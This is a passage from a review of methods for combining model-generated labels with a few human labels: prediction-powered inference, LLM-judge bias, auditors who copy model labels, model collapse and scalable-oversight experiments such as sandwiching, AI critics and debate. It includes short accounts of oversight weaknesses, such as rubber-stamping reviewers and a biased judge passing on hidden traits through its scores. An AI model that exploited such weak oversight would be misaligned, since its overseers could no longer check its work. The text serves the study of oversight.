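*"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves that a labeller's scores cannot bias an estimate of this kind, even if they are chosen to mislead by someone who knows the right answers. Bad scores can only increase the number of human labels needed for a precise estimate.

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, use known probabilities to decide which labels experts should replace:

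1. The team chooses the highest error rate it will tolerate and the risk it will accept of exceeding that rate.
2. Experts label a random sample selected with known probabilities.
3. For each possible confidence cut-off, the team calculates an upper bound on the errors that would remain if it kept all model labels above the cut-off.
4. The team keeps as many confident labels as the bound allows, and experts label the rest.

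In the example, replacing the 20,000 unsure labels would leave 5,000 confident errors, or 5% of the dataset. A team that tolerated only 2% would also have to send many of the confident labels to experts. The guarantee depends on the experts being right. It holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, though experts may then have to check more labels.

### Correcting an average with a few human labels

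Often a team wants to know an average, such as the share of messages that are harmful or how often one model's answers beat another's. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines cheap model labels with a small random sample of human ones. It starts from an identity:

true average = average model label + average of (true label − model label)

The model labels every item, so the team knows the first term almost exactly. It estimates the second from the items that people have checked:

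corrected average = model's average on all *N* items + average of (human label − model label) on the *n* checked items

Suppose a dataset contains 100,000 messages, of which 20,000 are harmful. A model labels 30,000 as harmful, but only 18,000 of those are harmful and the other 12,000 are not. People then label 500 random messages without error. On average, they find 100 harmful messages in a sample of that size, while the model labels 150 as harmful. The model's rate is therefore 10 percentage points too high on average, and subtracting that from its overall rate of 30% gives a corrected rate of 20%.

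The variance of this estimate is

Var(model label) / *N* + Var(human label − model label) / *n*

With 100,000 model labels, the first term is tiny. The second term is small if the human and model labels usually match or differ by a constant amount. In the example, the 95% margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the 500 human labels alone.

A refinement called PPI++ gives more weight to the model labels when they track the human ones closely, and less when they don't. This cuts the margin in the example to 2.7 points. With unlimited model labels and the best weight, the human labels are worth

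1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many as they would be alone, where ρ is the correlation between human and model labels. Here ρ² is 0.43, so the best possible gain is a factor of 1.75. With 100,000 model labels, the 500 human labels are worth about 870.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this into a planning rule: the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of about ρ². A correlation with ρ² = 0.5 halves the number, and one with ρ² = 0.9 cuts it by up to 90%.

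Extra model labels soon stop making an estimate more precise. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) combined 30 human annotations with 60,000 queries judged by Claude 3 Sonnet to estimate how often a search engine's top four results were relevant. Adding the model's judgments reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human annotations would have achieved alone. Using only 3,000 of the model-judged queries gave nearly the same standard error.

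Keeping the model's probabilities, not just its final labels, also helps. Wang and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Hard Labels* with three models and three datasets of political and social texts. After a plain correction, using probabilities instead of final labels reduced the error of the estimates by 3% to 21%. But on the hate-speech dataset, applying the same correction to final labels from all three models gave larger errors than using the same number of human labels without the model.

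### Why a judge seldom doubles the human data

Correction matters most when developers use an LLM judge to compare models. In Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Llama 3 70B correctly answered 79% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When the researchers used its answers as the answer key for ten leading models, the resulting ranking was badly out of order. They show that, without further assumptions, a judge would have to agree with the truth over 99% of the time for a team to be sure of correctly ranking two models that differ by two points.

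Human labels can remove this bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many of them a judge can save. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, ρ² is at most 0.5. An unbiased method that draws its human labels at random can then at most double the effective number of human labels, however many judge labels it uses.

An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose a new model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge grades 900 of the 1,000 correctly. At best, the judge marks all 100 wrong answers as wrong, and its 100 mistakes are right answers that it also marks as wrong. Half of its 200 "wrong" verdicts are then mistaken. In this best case ρ² is 0.44, and the human labels give the same precision as 1.8 times as many labels would without the judge. As the model and the judge both approach perfection, this factor approaches two.

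A judge that usually agrees with the truth does not necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. If 5% of answers are wrong and the judge marks a random 5% as wrong, it agrees with the truth 90.5% of the time and gets the overall error rate right. But its verdicts are uncorrelated with the truth, so they save no human labels.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the best possible gain stayed below two except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's probabilities helped somewhat but did not raise the gain above two for the strongest models.

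These judges are now old, but better judges don't remove the limit if the models they evaluate have also improved. The limit loosens when judging is easier than doing the task. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, an evaluation could need as few as a quarter of the human labels. Judging may be easier when it means checking a quotation against its source, but often isn't when it means grading a hard argument.

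### Corrections based on error rates

A team can also correct an average using the model's sensitivity and specificity, measured on human-labelled items. The share of messages that the model labels harmful is

sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

true share = (model's share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

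In the example, the model's sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 85%. The result is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 0.20, the same 20% as before.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Dividing by a small J magnifies sampling error, so the variance of the estimate grows as 1/J². According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), a judge that is 60% accurate on both classes needs roughly eleven times as many human labels as one that is 90% accurate before the correction is sure to reduce bias.

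In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect. They also tested both on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and corrected the results with a random tenth of the human votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++, a version of prediction-powered inference. With Rogan–Gladen they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, and the widest covered almost the whole possible range from 0 to 1.

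The judges contributed little even to the narrower intervals. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give intervals about 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The correction protected the estimate from the judges' bias, but using the judges doesn't seem to have reduced the number of human votes needed.

Error rates are attractive because a team might measure them once and reuse them, whereas prediction-powered inference normally needs new human labels for each model under evaluation. Reuse is safe only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where it didn't. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

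| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++ with separate human labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| True difference | +4.8 points | |

Correcting the scores with shared error rates gave a much worse answer than leaving them uncorrected. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, which requires human labels for each one and so loses some of the savings from reuse.

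Other methods try to avoid using reference labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) combines several imperfect labels for each item, much as the Dawid-Skene method does, and unrecorded copying would invalidate its results too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) suggests using a few trusted labels to test such assumptions for each judge and task. It found a strong preference for longer answers in the cheap models among its 15 judges but none in the most capable ones, so a correction suited to one judge could distort another's scores.

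### Choosing checks as the work goes on

An audit can use its early results to decide what to check next. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) send each item to a person with a probability that rises with the estimated uncertainty of the human label. They update these estimates as new human labels arrive. They also keep each item's probability above a minimum, record it, and use it to weight the human label.

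Their intervals also remain valid if the team looks at the results after every label and stops whenever it likes. With ordinary 95% intervals, a team that keeps looking until the interval excludes some value will reach a false conclusion more than 5% of the time.

On Chatbot Arena data, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. But the option to stop early requires many extra labels. For a win rate near 50%, an ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs only about 385 human labels on a random sample, and no model. A team that can fix its sample size in advance may be better off doing so.

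*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a riskier way to save labels when estimating how closely an LLM judge's scores follow human scores. The method draws 20 random subsets of the data and measures how well the judge agrees with other models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to that on the full dataset. Compared with using a single random subset, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% and the number of annotations needed by 32.5%.

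The method no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate. It works only if a subset that is representative of how well models agree with each other is also representative of how well the judge agrees with people. This may not hold because models share many errors, so a team could check it on an existing human-labelled dataset before relying on it.

### When the auditors copy the model

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. Suppose the 500 auditors' labels in the harmful-message example come from shown-label review, and the auditors copy the model on a random 90% of items and judge the rest correctly. On average, the gap between human and model labels shrinks from −10 points to −1, and the corrected share of harmful messages is 29%. With a copy rate of *r*,

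corrected average = true average + *r* × (model's average − true average)

so 90% of the model's bias remains.

| | Auditors judge every item | Auditors copy 90% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected share of harmful messages (truth: 20%) | 20% | 29% |
| 95% margin of error, plain correction | ±3.2 points | ±1.1 points |
| Apparent sensitivity of the model | 90% | 99.3% |
| Apparent specificity of the model | 85% | 98.3% |
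| Apparent worth of 500 human labels, PPI++ | 870 labels | 7,100 labels |

The interval for the copied labels runs from about 28% to 30%, so it misses the true value and is a third as wide as it should be. It is narrow because the human and model labels hardly ever differ, and the formula treats that agreement as evidence of an excellent model. Rogan–Gladen also gives 29%, because the copied labels inflate the model's sensitivity and specificity. Auditing more items would narrow the interval but leave it around the wrong answer.

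An unusually large saving in human labels can therefore be a warning sign. If 500 human labels appear to be as informative as 7,100, either the model is nearly perfect or the auditors have been copying it. Copying also undermines the procedure of Candès and colleagues. In their setting, a dataset with 10% wrong labels would appear to have only 1% wrong, and a team that tolerated 5% errors would probably keep every model label. A second auditor who sees the same labels doesn't help, for the same reason that copying misled the Dawid-Skene method.

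If the team has measured the copy rate with a blind arm, it can correct the average gap by dividing it by 1 − *r*. In the example, −1 / 0.1 restores the gap of −10 points. But this also multiplies the sampling error by ten, so the margin becomes about ±10 points. Even if the team knows the copy rate exactly, the 500 copied labels then give slightly less precision than 50 blind ones. If auditors copy more or less often when the model is wrong, the correction also gives the wrong answer. Having 50 items judged blind takes less work and avoids this error.

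Showing annotators the model's labels doesn't always inflate an audit's results. *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) examined objects that a model had detected in images but that the reference annotations omitted. Two annotators who worked without the model's labels accepted 66% and 77% of these detections as valid. In a comparable audit with the labels visible, the figure was 63%. Copying the labels would have raised it. The 11-point gap between the two blind annotators was the larger problem.

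An audit corrects model labels towards the auditors' labels, which can be wrong even when the auditors are blind. If the auditors in the harmful-message example were blind but only 85% accurate on each class, they would label 0.2 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 29% of messages harmful. The corrected figure would again be 29%, even without any copying. It would exceed the true 20% because the auditors would mislabel some of the 80% of messages that are harmless.

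Better reference labels can change the result substantially. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) reports that the human reference labels for Meta's business chatbots needed revision. *"You" Is Not Toxic*, which studied whether toxic comments attract toxic replies, estimated a risk ratio of about 1.63 with one rater per label and 2.39 with all available raters. A team with money for 1,000 judgements may therefore learn more from several careful, blind judgements on each of 200 items than from one quick judgement on each of 1,000.

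## Does a little human input improve the model trained on the data?

The corrections in the last section make an average more accurate but leave every wrong label in the dataset. Training uses the labels themselves, so it matters how many are wrong and whether the errors follow a pattern. More data can average out random errors, but a model trained on patterned errors learns the pattern. Human input is most valuable where it corrects patterned errors.

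### Random errors average out

Suppose each label on a two-class task has the same probability η of being wrong, whatever the item. A classifier that is wrong on a share *R* of items will disagree with the noisy labels on a share

η + (1 − 2η)*R*

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, derives this by adding the probabilities of two cases: the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or the reverse. If η is below one half, a classifier with fewer real errors also has fewer apparent errors. With enough data, the classifier that best fits the noisy labels is therefore still the one with the fewest real errors.

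Label noise makes good and bad classifiers harder to tell apart. If one classifier is perfect and another is wrong on 10% of items, their apparent error rates differ by 8 percentage points when the labels are 90% accurate, but by only 4 points when the labels are 70% accurate. Detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many labels. In general, a label with accuracy *p* is worth roughly (2*p* − 1)² perfect labels, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/(2*p* − 1)².

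| Label accuracy | Perfect labels that 100 such labels are worth |
|---|---|
| 55% | 1 |
| 70% | 16 |
| 85% | 49 |
| 90% | 64 |
| 95% | 81 |
| 99% | 96 |

One 90% accurate label is therefore worth about four 70% accurate ones. This ratio is approximate because it comes from a worst-case guarantee. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) finds the same factor whether a team buys one label for each of many items or buys several labels per item and takes the majority vote.

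If errors were random, careful review would rarely be worth its price. In the running example, a second blind reviewer who settled the disputed replies raised accuracy from 90% to 95.2%. By the rule, 100,000 reviewed labels are then as useful as about 128,000 unreviewed ones. At the prices Banerjee and colleagues estimated, the 122,000 human judgements would cost about $159,000, while 28,000 extra synthetic examples would cost about $280.

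### Trained models learn patterned errors

The rule fails when the errors share a pattern. Suppose one message in ten is sarcastic, and a model labels every sarcastic message wrongly and every other message correctly. Its labels are 90% accurate, but a classifier trained on them will learn to misread sarcasm, and more labels won't raise its accuracy above about 90%. Enough labels with random errors would produce a better classifier, even if only 70% of them were right.

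The chance of error can vary between items without doing this kind of damage, as long as every kind of item gets the right label more than half of the time. Review can therefore make the labels more accurate without a matching improvement in the trained model. Suppose reviewers correct 44% of the wrong labels on sarcastic messages, the catch rate of the teachers who rated videos with planted errors. The dataset is now 94.4% accurate, but 56% of sarcastic messages still have the wrong label, so a classifier that learns the majority label for each kind of message is no better than before. If the reviewers caught 60%, most sarcastic messages would have the right label and the classifier could learn to classify them correctly. Real training is less clear-cut, and even at 44% a model that outputs probabilities would at least become less sure about sarcastic messages.

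In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) saw the effect of patterned errors in practice. They trained a small text classifier on labels from two language models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and compared it with the same classifier trained on reference labels. The table gives the classifier's average accuracy over five training runs.

| Task | Reference labels | 3B model's labels | 7B model's labels | 7B model's labels, unstable ones replaced |
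|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Product categories | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 95.1% |
| Political manifestos | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 81.6% |
| Offensive tweets | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 89.2% |

Training classifiers on model labels did almost no harm on film reviews but a lot on political manifestos. Both the labelling models and the classifiers trained on their labels did worst on rare classes. With model labels, accuracy also stopped improving earlier as the training set grew. Lu and Smith explain this by splitting the classifier's error into two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks as labels are added. The other comes from the labelling model's own errors, and more labels from the same model cannot reduce it.

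They then replaced some of the 7B model's labels with human ones. Replacing the labels that the model was least certain about slightly lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, although it helped with rare classes on two of them. The model was probably confident about many of its errors. Replacing the labels that changed when its instructions contained different examples recovered more than half of the lost accuracy on every task. Both labelling models were small. Today's best models would make fewer errors, but human labels would still help most where the model is consistently wrong.

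Some patterns are too faint to see in any single label. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had one model write invented syllables or numbers and a judge model that preferred a particular animal score them. Training on the scores moved the first model's preference towards that animal, compared with a run whose judge preferred a different one. A reviewer would have had no grounds for rejecting any of the scores, because there is no right answer to which string of nonsense is better. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge's preference labels can also pass on its traits.

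### Human labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that a small share of human labels can improve a large dataset. The team collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or responses written by language models.

The first stage covered about one million pairs in eight rounds. Each round worked as follows:

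1. Human annotators verified preference labels for a set of pairs.
2. The team trained a reward model on labels from language models and tested it against the human-verified ones.
3. For each human-verified pair, they retrieved up to eight similar unverified pairs, taking more where the reward model had been wrong or unsure.
4. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs by vote, after seeing similar pairs with human-verified labels as examples.

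The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. The team trained another reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. They used this model, along with the best reward model from the first stage and the language models, to decide which labels to keep.

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the project over about nine months. Liu and colleagues put the number of fully verified pairs below 500,000. At the pace they report, 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, the total would be about 80,000 to 120,000, or less than half a percent of the 26 million pairs.

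The annotators could consult search engines and leading language models, although the rules forbade them to rely entirely on a model. For many pairs with an objective answer, a language model had already marked each response correct or incorrect before the annotator read it. The "human-verified" labels therefore came partly from annotators who had been shown a model's verdict.

#### What happened without human labels

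Liu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds without any human labels. They also tested whether the labels that the process had rejected became useful data when flipped, so that the other response counted as better. The table shows the reward model's average benchmark score after the last round.

| Training data | Rejected labels left out | Rejected labels flipped and added |
|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 74.2 | 74.5 |
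| Human labels included | 79.0 | 83.0 |

The score was 72.2 with the original, unfiltered labels. Human labels added 4.8 points when the team discarded rejected labels and 8.5 points when they flipped them. Flipping helped only with human labels, presumably because they made it easier to identify which labels were wrong. In an earlier test, 12 million additional unfiltered pairs produced almost no improvement, as one would expect if the errors followed a pattern.

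The first round gave smaller differences. Filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs raised the score by 0.9 points over filtering without them. This probably explains much of how so few human labels could affect so many pairs, since one corrected example can change how a model labels every similar pair.

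A separate test compared three ways of working for the annotators:

- Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4.
- Annotators who also saw notes from a language model, including guidelines for judging that particular pair, raised it to 72.1.
- Annotators who followed the full protocol, with search engines and language models to consult, raised it to 74.2.

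Unaided human judgement improved the score by 0.4 points, an eighth of the full gain. That improvement could be noise, because the three groups labelled different pairs, and reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before the test.

These results are good evidence that the pipeline worked better with people in it. They don't show how much of the benefit came from human judgement, because removing the people also removed the searches and model consultations behind their labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their language models may have been too weak to label well alone, and they could not afford to use the strongest models of the time at scale. Current models might narrow the gap.

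The team also didn't test thin oversight. Their annotators followed a strict protocol, spent up to five minutes on each pair and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. If the annotators had copied the models' labels, the human-labelled examples would have trained the models on their own errors.

### How good must a verifier be?

The second stage of Skywork-Reward-V2 relied on filtering, which researchers have also studied as a remedy for model collapse. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how accurate a verifier has to be to prevent it. Their verifier, which can be a person or a model, discards any label it rejects. On a two-class task with unlimited data, training succeeds if the share of wrong labels before filtering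 is below

1 / (1 + (1 − *c*) / (1 − *f*))

where *c* is the verifier's catch rate and *f* the false overturn rate. This amounts to requiring that right labels outnumber wrong ones after filtering. Without any filtering, the limit is 50%. The blind reviewer in the running example raises it to 85%, and the copying reviewer only to 52%.

Feng and colleagues trained a model to calculate the eigenvalues of matrices, a task where they could check every answer. A new model trained on ten million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original. Keeping only the correct answers nearly doubled the new model's accuracy. A verifier that kept every correct answer needed to reject only about 46% of the wrong ones for the new model to beat the original.

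A more capable verifier did not always select better data. Feng and colleagues used Llama 2 to write news summaries. Selecting among them with Llama 3, a better summariser, worked about as well as choosing at random, but selecting with Llama 2 itself produced a better model than the original.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, criticise this theory's assumption that errors are random. In their analysis, a verifier accepts data that comes close enough to its own beliefs. Filtering at first improves the model by removing noise, but over many rounds the model converges on the verifier's beliefs, including the mistaken ones. A stricter verifier changes how fast the model converges but not what it converges on.

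The early gains can still be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own filtered output. By the end, its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. But if the verifier is biased, the gains level off and may reverse. A reviewer who consistently favours long answers could improve a model for several rounds while steadily making it more long-winded.

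### Human-written examples

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for small amounts of human data. The study used eight datasets, four for checking claims against a text and four for answering questions about one. A language model wrote new claims or questions, with answers, from the same texts. Ashok and May then replaced more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones, keeping the total number of examples constant, and trained a model on each mixture.

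On almost all the datasets, replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it much more. In training sets of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human examples reliably gave better results than including none. The pattern held with stronger generators, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Ashok and May also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would match the benefit of adding 200 human ones. The table gives the median for four datasets.

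| Dataset | Synthetic examples needed to match 200 human ones |
|---|---|
| FairyTaleQA (questions about children's stories) | 36,901 |
| WANLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 16,905 |
| ROPES (reasoning about a passage) | 6,006 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 237 |

The larger figures are rough because they come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data. If a human example costs 130 times as much as a synthetic one, as Banerjee and colleagues estimate, 200 human examples cost as much as 26,000 synthetic ones. At that ratio, the human examples would be the better buy only on FairyTaleQA, and writing a question usually costs more than labelling one.

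It isn't clear why the human examples helped so much. The synthetic questions were longer and copied more wording from the source text, but they were about as varied as the human ones. Because people also wrote the test questions, human training examples may have helped by resembling the test. To check this, Ashok and May trained on some claim-checking datasets and tested on another. More synthetic data still lowered accuracy, so the benefit of human examples does not come only from the quirks of one dataset.

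### Writing an example and approving one

Ashok and May's result does not show that 125 human approvals would help, because people wrote the claims and questions in their human examples. Such examples can contain topics, phrasings and kinds of reasoning that the language model would not have produced. A reviewer who approves or rejects synthetic examples can only choose among what the model wrote. If the model never writes a question that requires combining two passages, the approved data won't contain one either.

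An approval also carries much less information, because a yes-or-no verdict provides at most one bit. In the running example, 125 verdicts provide about 19 bits of information about the right labels if they come from the blind reviewer, and about one bit if they come from the copying reviewer.

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reports that model collapse tends to occur when training lacks enough natural data, and that mixing clean data with synthetic data reduces it. This research doesn't show that human approval of synthetic text gives the same protection, because approved text is still synthetic. Approval can help by moving the model towards what the reviewer believes, as Yi and colleagues describe, but the result then depends on the reviewer's judgement.

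*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) points out that filtered synthetic data can outperform human-written data. In Feng and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the best eighth of the synthetic summaries trained a better model than the full set of professionally written ones. But the filter chose those summaries by comparing them with the professional ones, so it still depended on human writing.

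A reviewer who rewrites a bad answer adds human-written material, while one who flips a preference label adds only a judgement. Skywork-Reward-V2 is evidence for the value of judgements, but its developers used them to guide the labelling of millions of other pairs. Without that step, checking a few examples can hardly affect training. If a reviewer approves 125 of 5,000 synthetic examples and changes nothing, the training data is unchanged. If the labels are 90% accurate, even a perfect reviewer who checks 125 of them would correct only about 12 or 13 of the 5,000.

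## What does this mean for claims of scalable oversight?

Reviewers who approve labels in bulk usually lack the time to check them. Scalable oversight addresses a harder problem, where the AI's work is too long or too technical for people to judge reliably even when they try. The usual solution is to have AI help them. The two problems overlap in practice, because a person who accepts the AI's help without judging it is also rubber-stamping. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also mean spreading review over many items.

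High accuracy from assisted people therefore isn't enough to show that a method works. Even though the copying reviewer in the running example contributes almost nothing, the reviewer's labels are 89.5% accurate.

### Three ways for AI to help

Most proposals belong to one of three families:

- An AI critic points out possible flaws in another model's output, and a person decides which of them are real.
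- In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models defend opposing answers and a person picks the winner. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute.
- Task-splitting divides a question into parts that a person can judge and then combines the answers. To check a summary of a book, for example, people could first check summaries of its chapters.

According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. The evidence on these protocols comes from experiments.

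### Sandwiching

Experiments on scalable oversight are difficult because if nobody can judge the AI's answers, nobody can score the people overseeing it. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the model to do the task as well as they can without help from the experts, who only score the results at the end. The participants are in the position everyone would be in with a stronger AI, but the experts can tell whether they were misled.

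Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simple version, with existing answer keys in place of the experts, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Paid participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help and another 100 without it. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. The other answered questions from QuALITY about stories of about 5,000 words and had only five minutes for each question.

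| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model beat the model's best score by about ten points, so they did more than copy it. They contributed partly by questioning it skilfully. Some asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, and looked for inconsistencies. Others asked for a quotation from the story and searched for it. A program could do much of this, so the gain may partly reflect better prompting rather than human judgement. The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Compared with the plain prompt, the gain on exam questions would have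 been 18 points.

The experiment was easier than real oversight in that participants learned the right answer after every question, which helped them discover when to trust the model. Bowman and colleagues also left out one of the five participants in each group, because those two outperformed the model on their own. Even with feedback, people could be confidently wrong. The weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the exam questions, but it was right on only 81% of them. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was too weak for high-stakes use, though they found the results encouraging for research.

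### Critics and debate

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained LLM critics at OpenAI to comment on code. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same kind of code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", an example of what thin review can miss.

Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as critics did alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. The people helped by reducing false alarms, but this does not show that they can find errors the critic misses.

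Early results on debate depended on what the judge could see. In the first experiments, short debates between people did not help judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that debates between stronger models did help weaker judges, but the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that when debaters had no such advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

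*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer benefit from debate for people. The experiments had 507 participants and covered little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a short debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which could be right or wrong, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Combining several people's answers after a debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

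These scores are still low for a choice between two options. Five AI models answered such questions correctly 85% to 93% of the time when there was no debate and their instructions contained no false belief. Debate made people more accurate, but asking one of those models would have given better labels. Carro and colleagues show that debate can help a person who starts out wrong, but they don't show that the person improves on the AI.

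### Adding people to a stronger AI

Fact-checking provides the best evidence that people can improve on a more accurate AI. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built an AI rater that searched the web to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users was accurate. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote.

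The team kept the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and had people judge the 280 sentences it was least sure about. On those, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, so combined accuracy rose to 89.3%. The break-even rule explains why this worked. The odds that the AI was right were about 7 to 1 across all the sentences but only about 1.5 to 1 on the doubtful ones, so a reviewer can help there with a much lower ratio of catch rate to false overturn rate.

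Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help on the doubtful sentences. When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were more accurate where the AI was right but less accurate where it was wrong. Showing them only the AI's search results and quoted evidence avoided this trade-off. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not fall on the others (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help). In a larger follow-up, people with this evidence brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

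Some of that last gain probably came from practice, because the follow-up drew on people who had taken part in earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first round. When people with and without evidence were compared at the same time, individual accuracy differed by only four points. By a later round, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, the evidence made no significant difference, and showing people the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

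Sending people only the sentences the AI was unsure about also limits which errors they can fix. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences it was confident about. Nobody reviewed those sentences, so even perfect reviewers would have left more than half of the errors in place.

#### A wider range of tasks

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports much less success with a similar approach. Its questions came from nine sources and covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On the 952 test questions used for combining answers, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer of human raters was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination reached 69.3%, about four more right answers than GPT-5-mini alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish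 that gain from chance.

People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even always choosing the correct answer when either had it would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The model's confidence was little help in identifying those questions. On the deception tasks, it distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance.

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where the model was least confident. One kind, showing people the model's two most likely answers, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. People had mostly adopted correct suggestions, since their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong.

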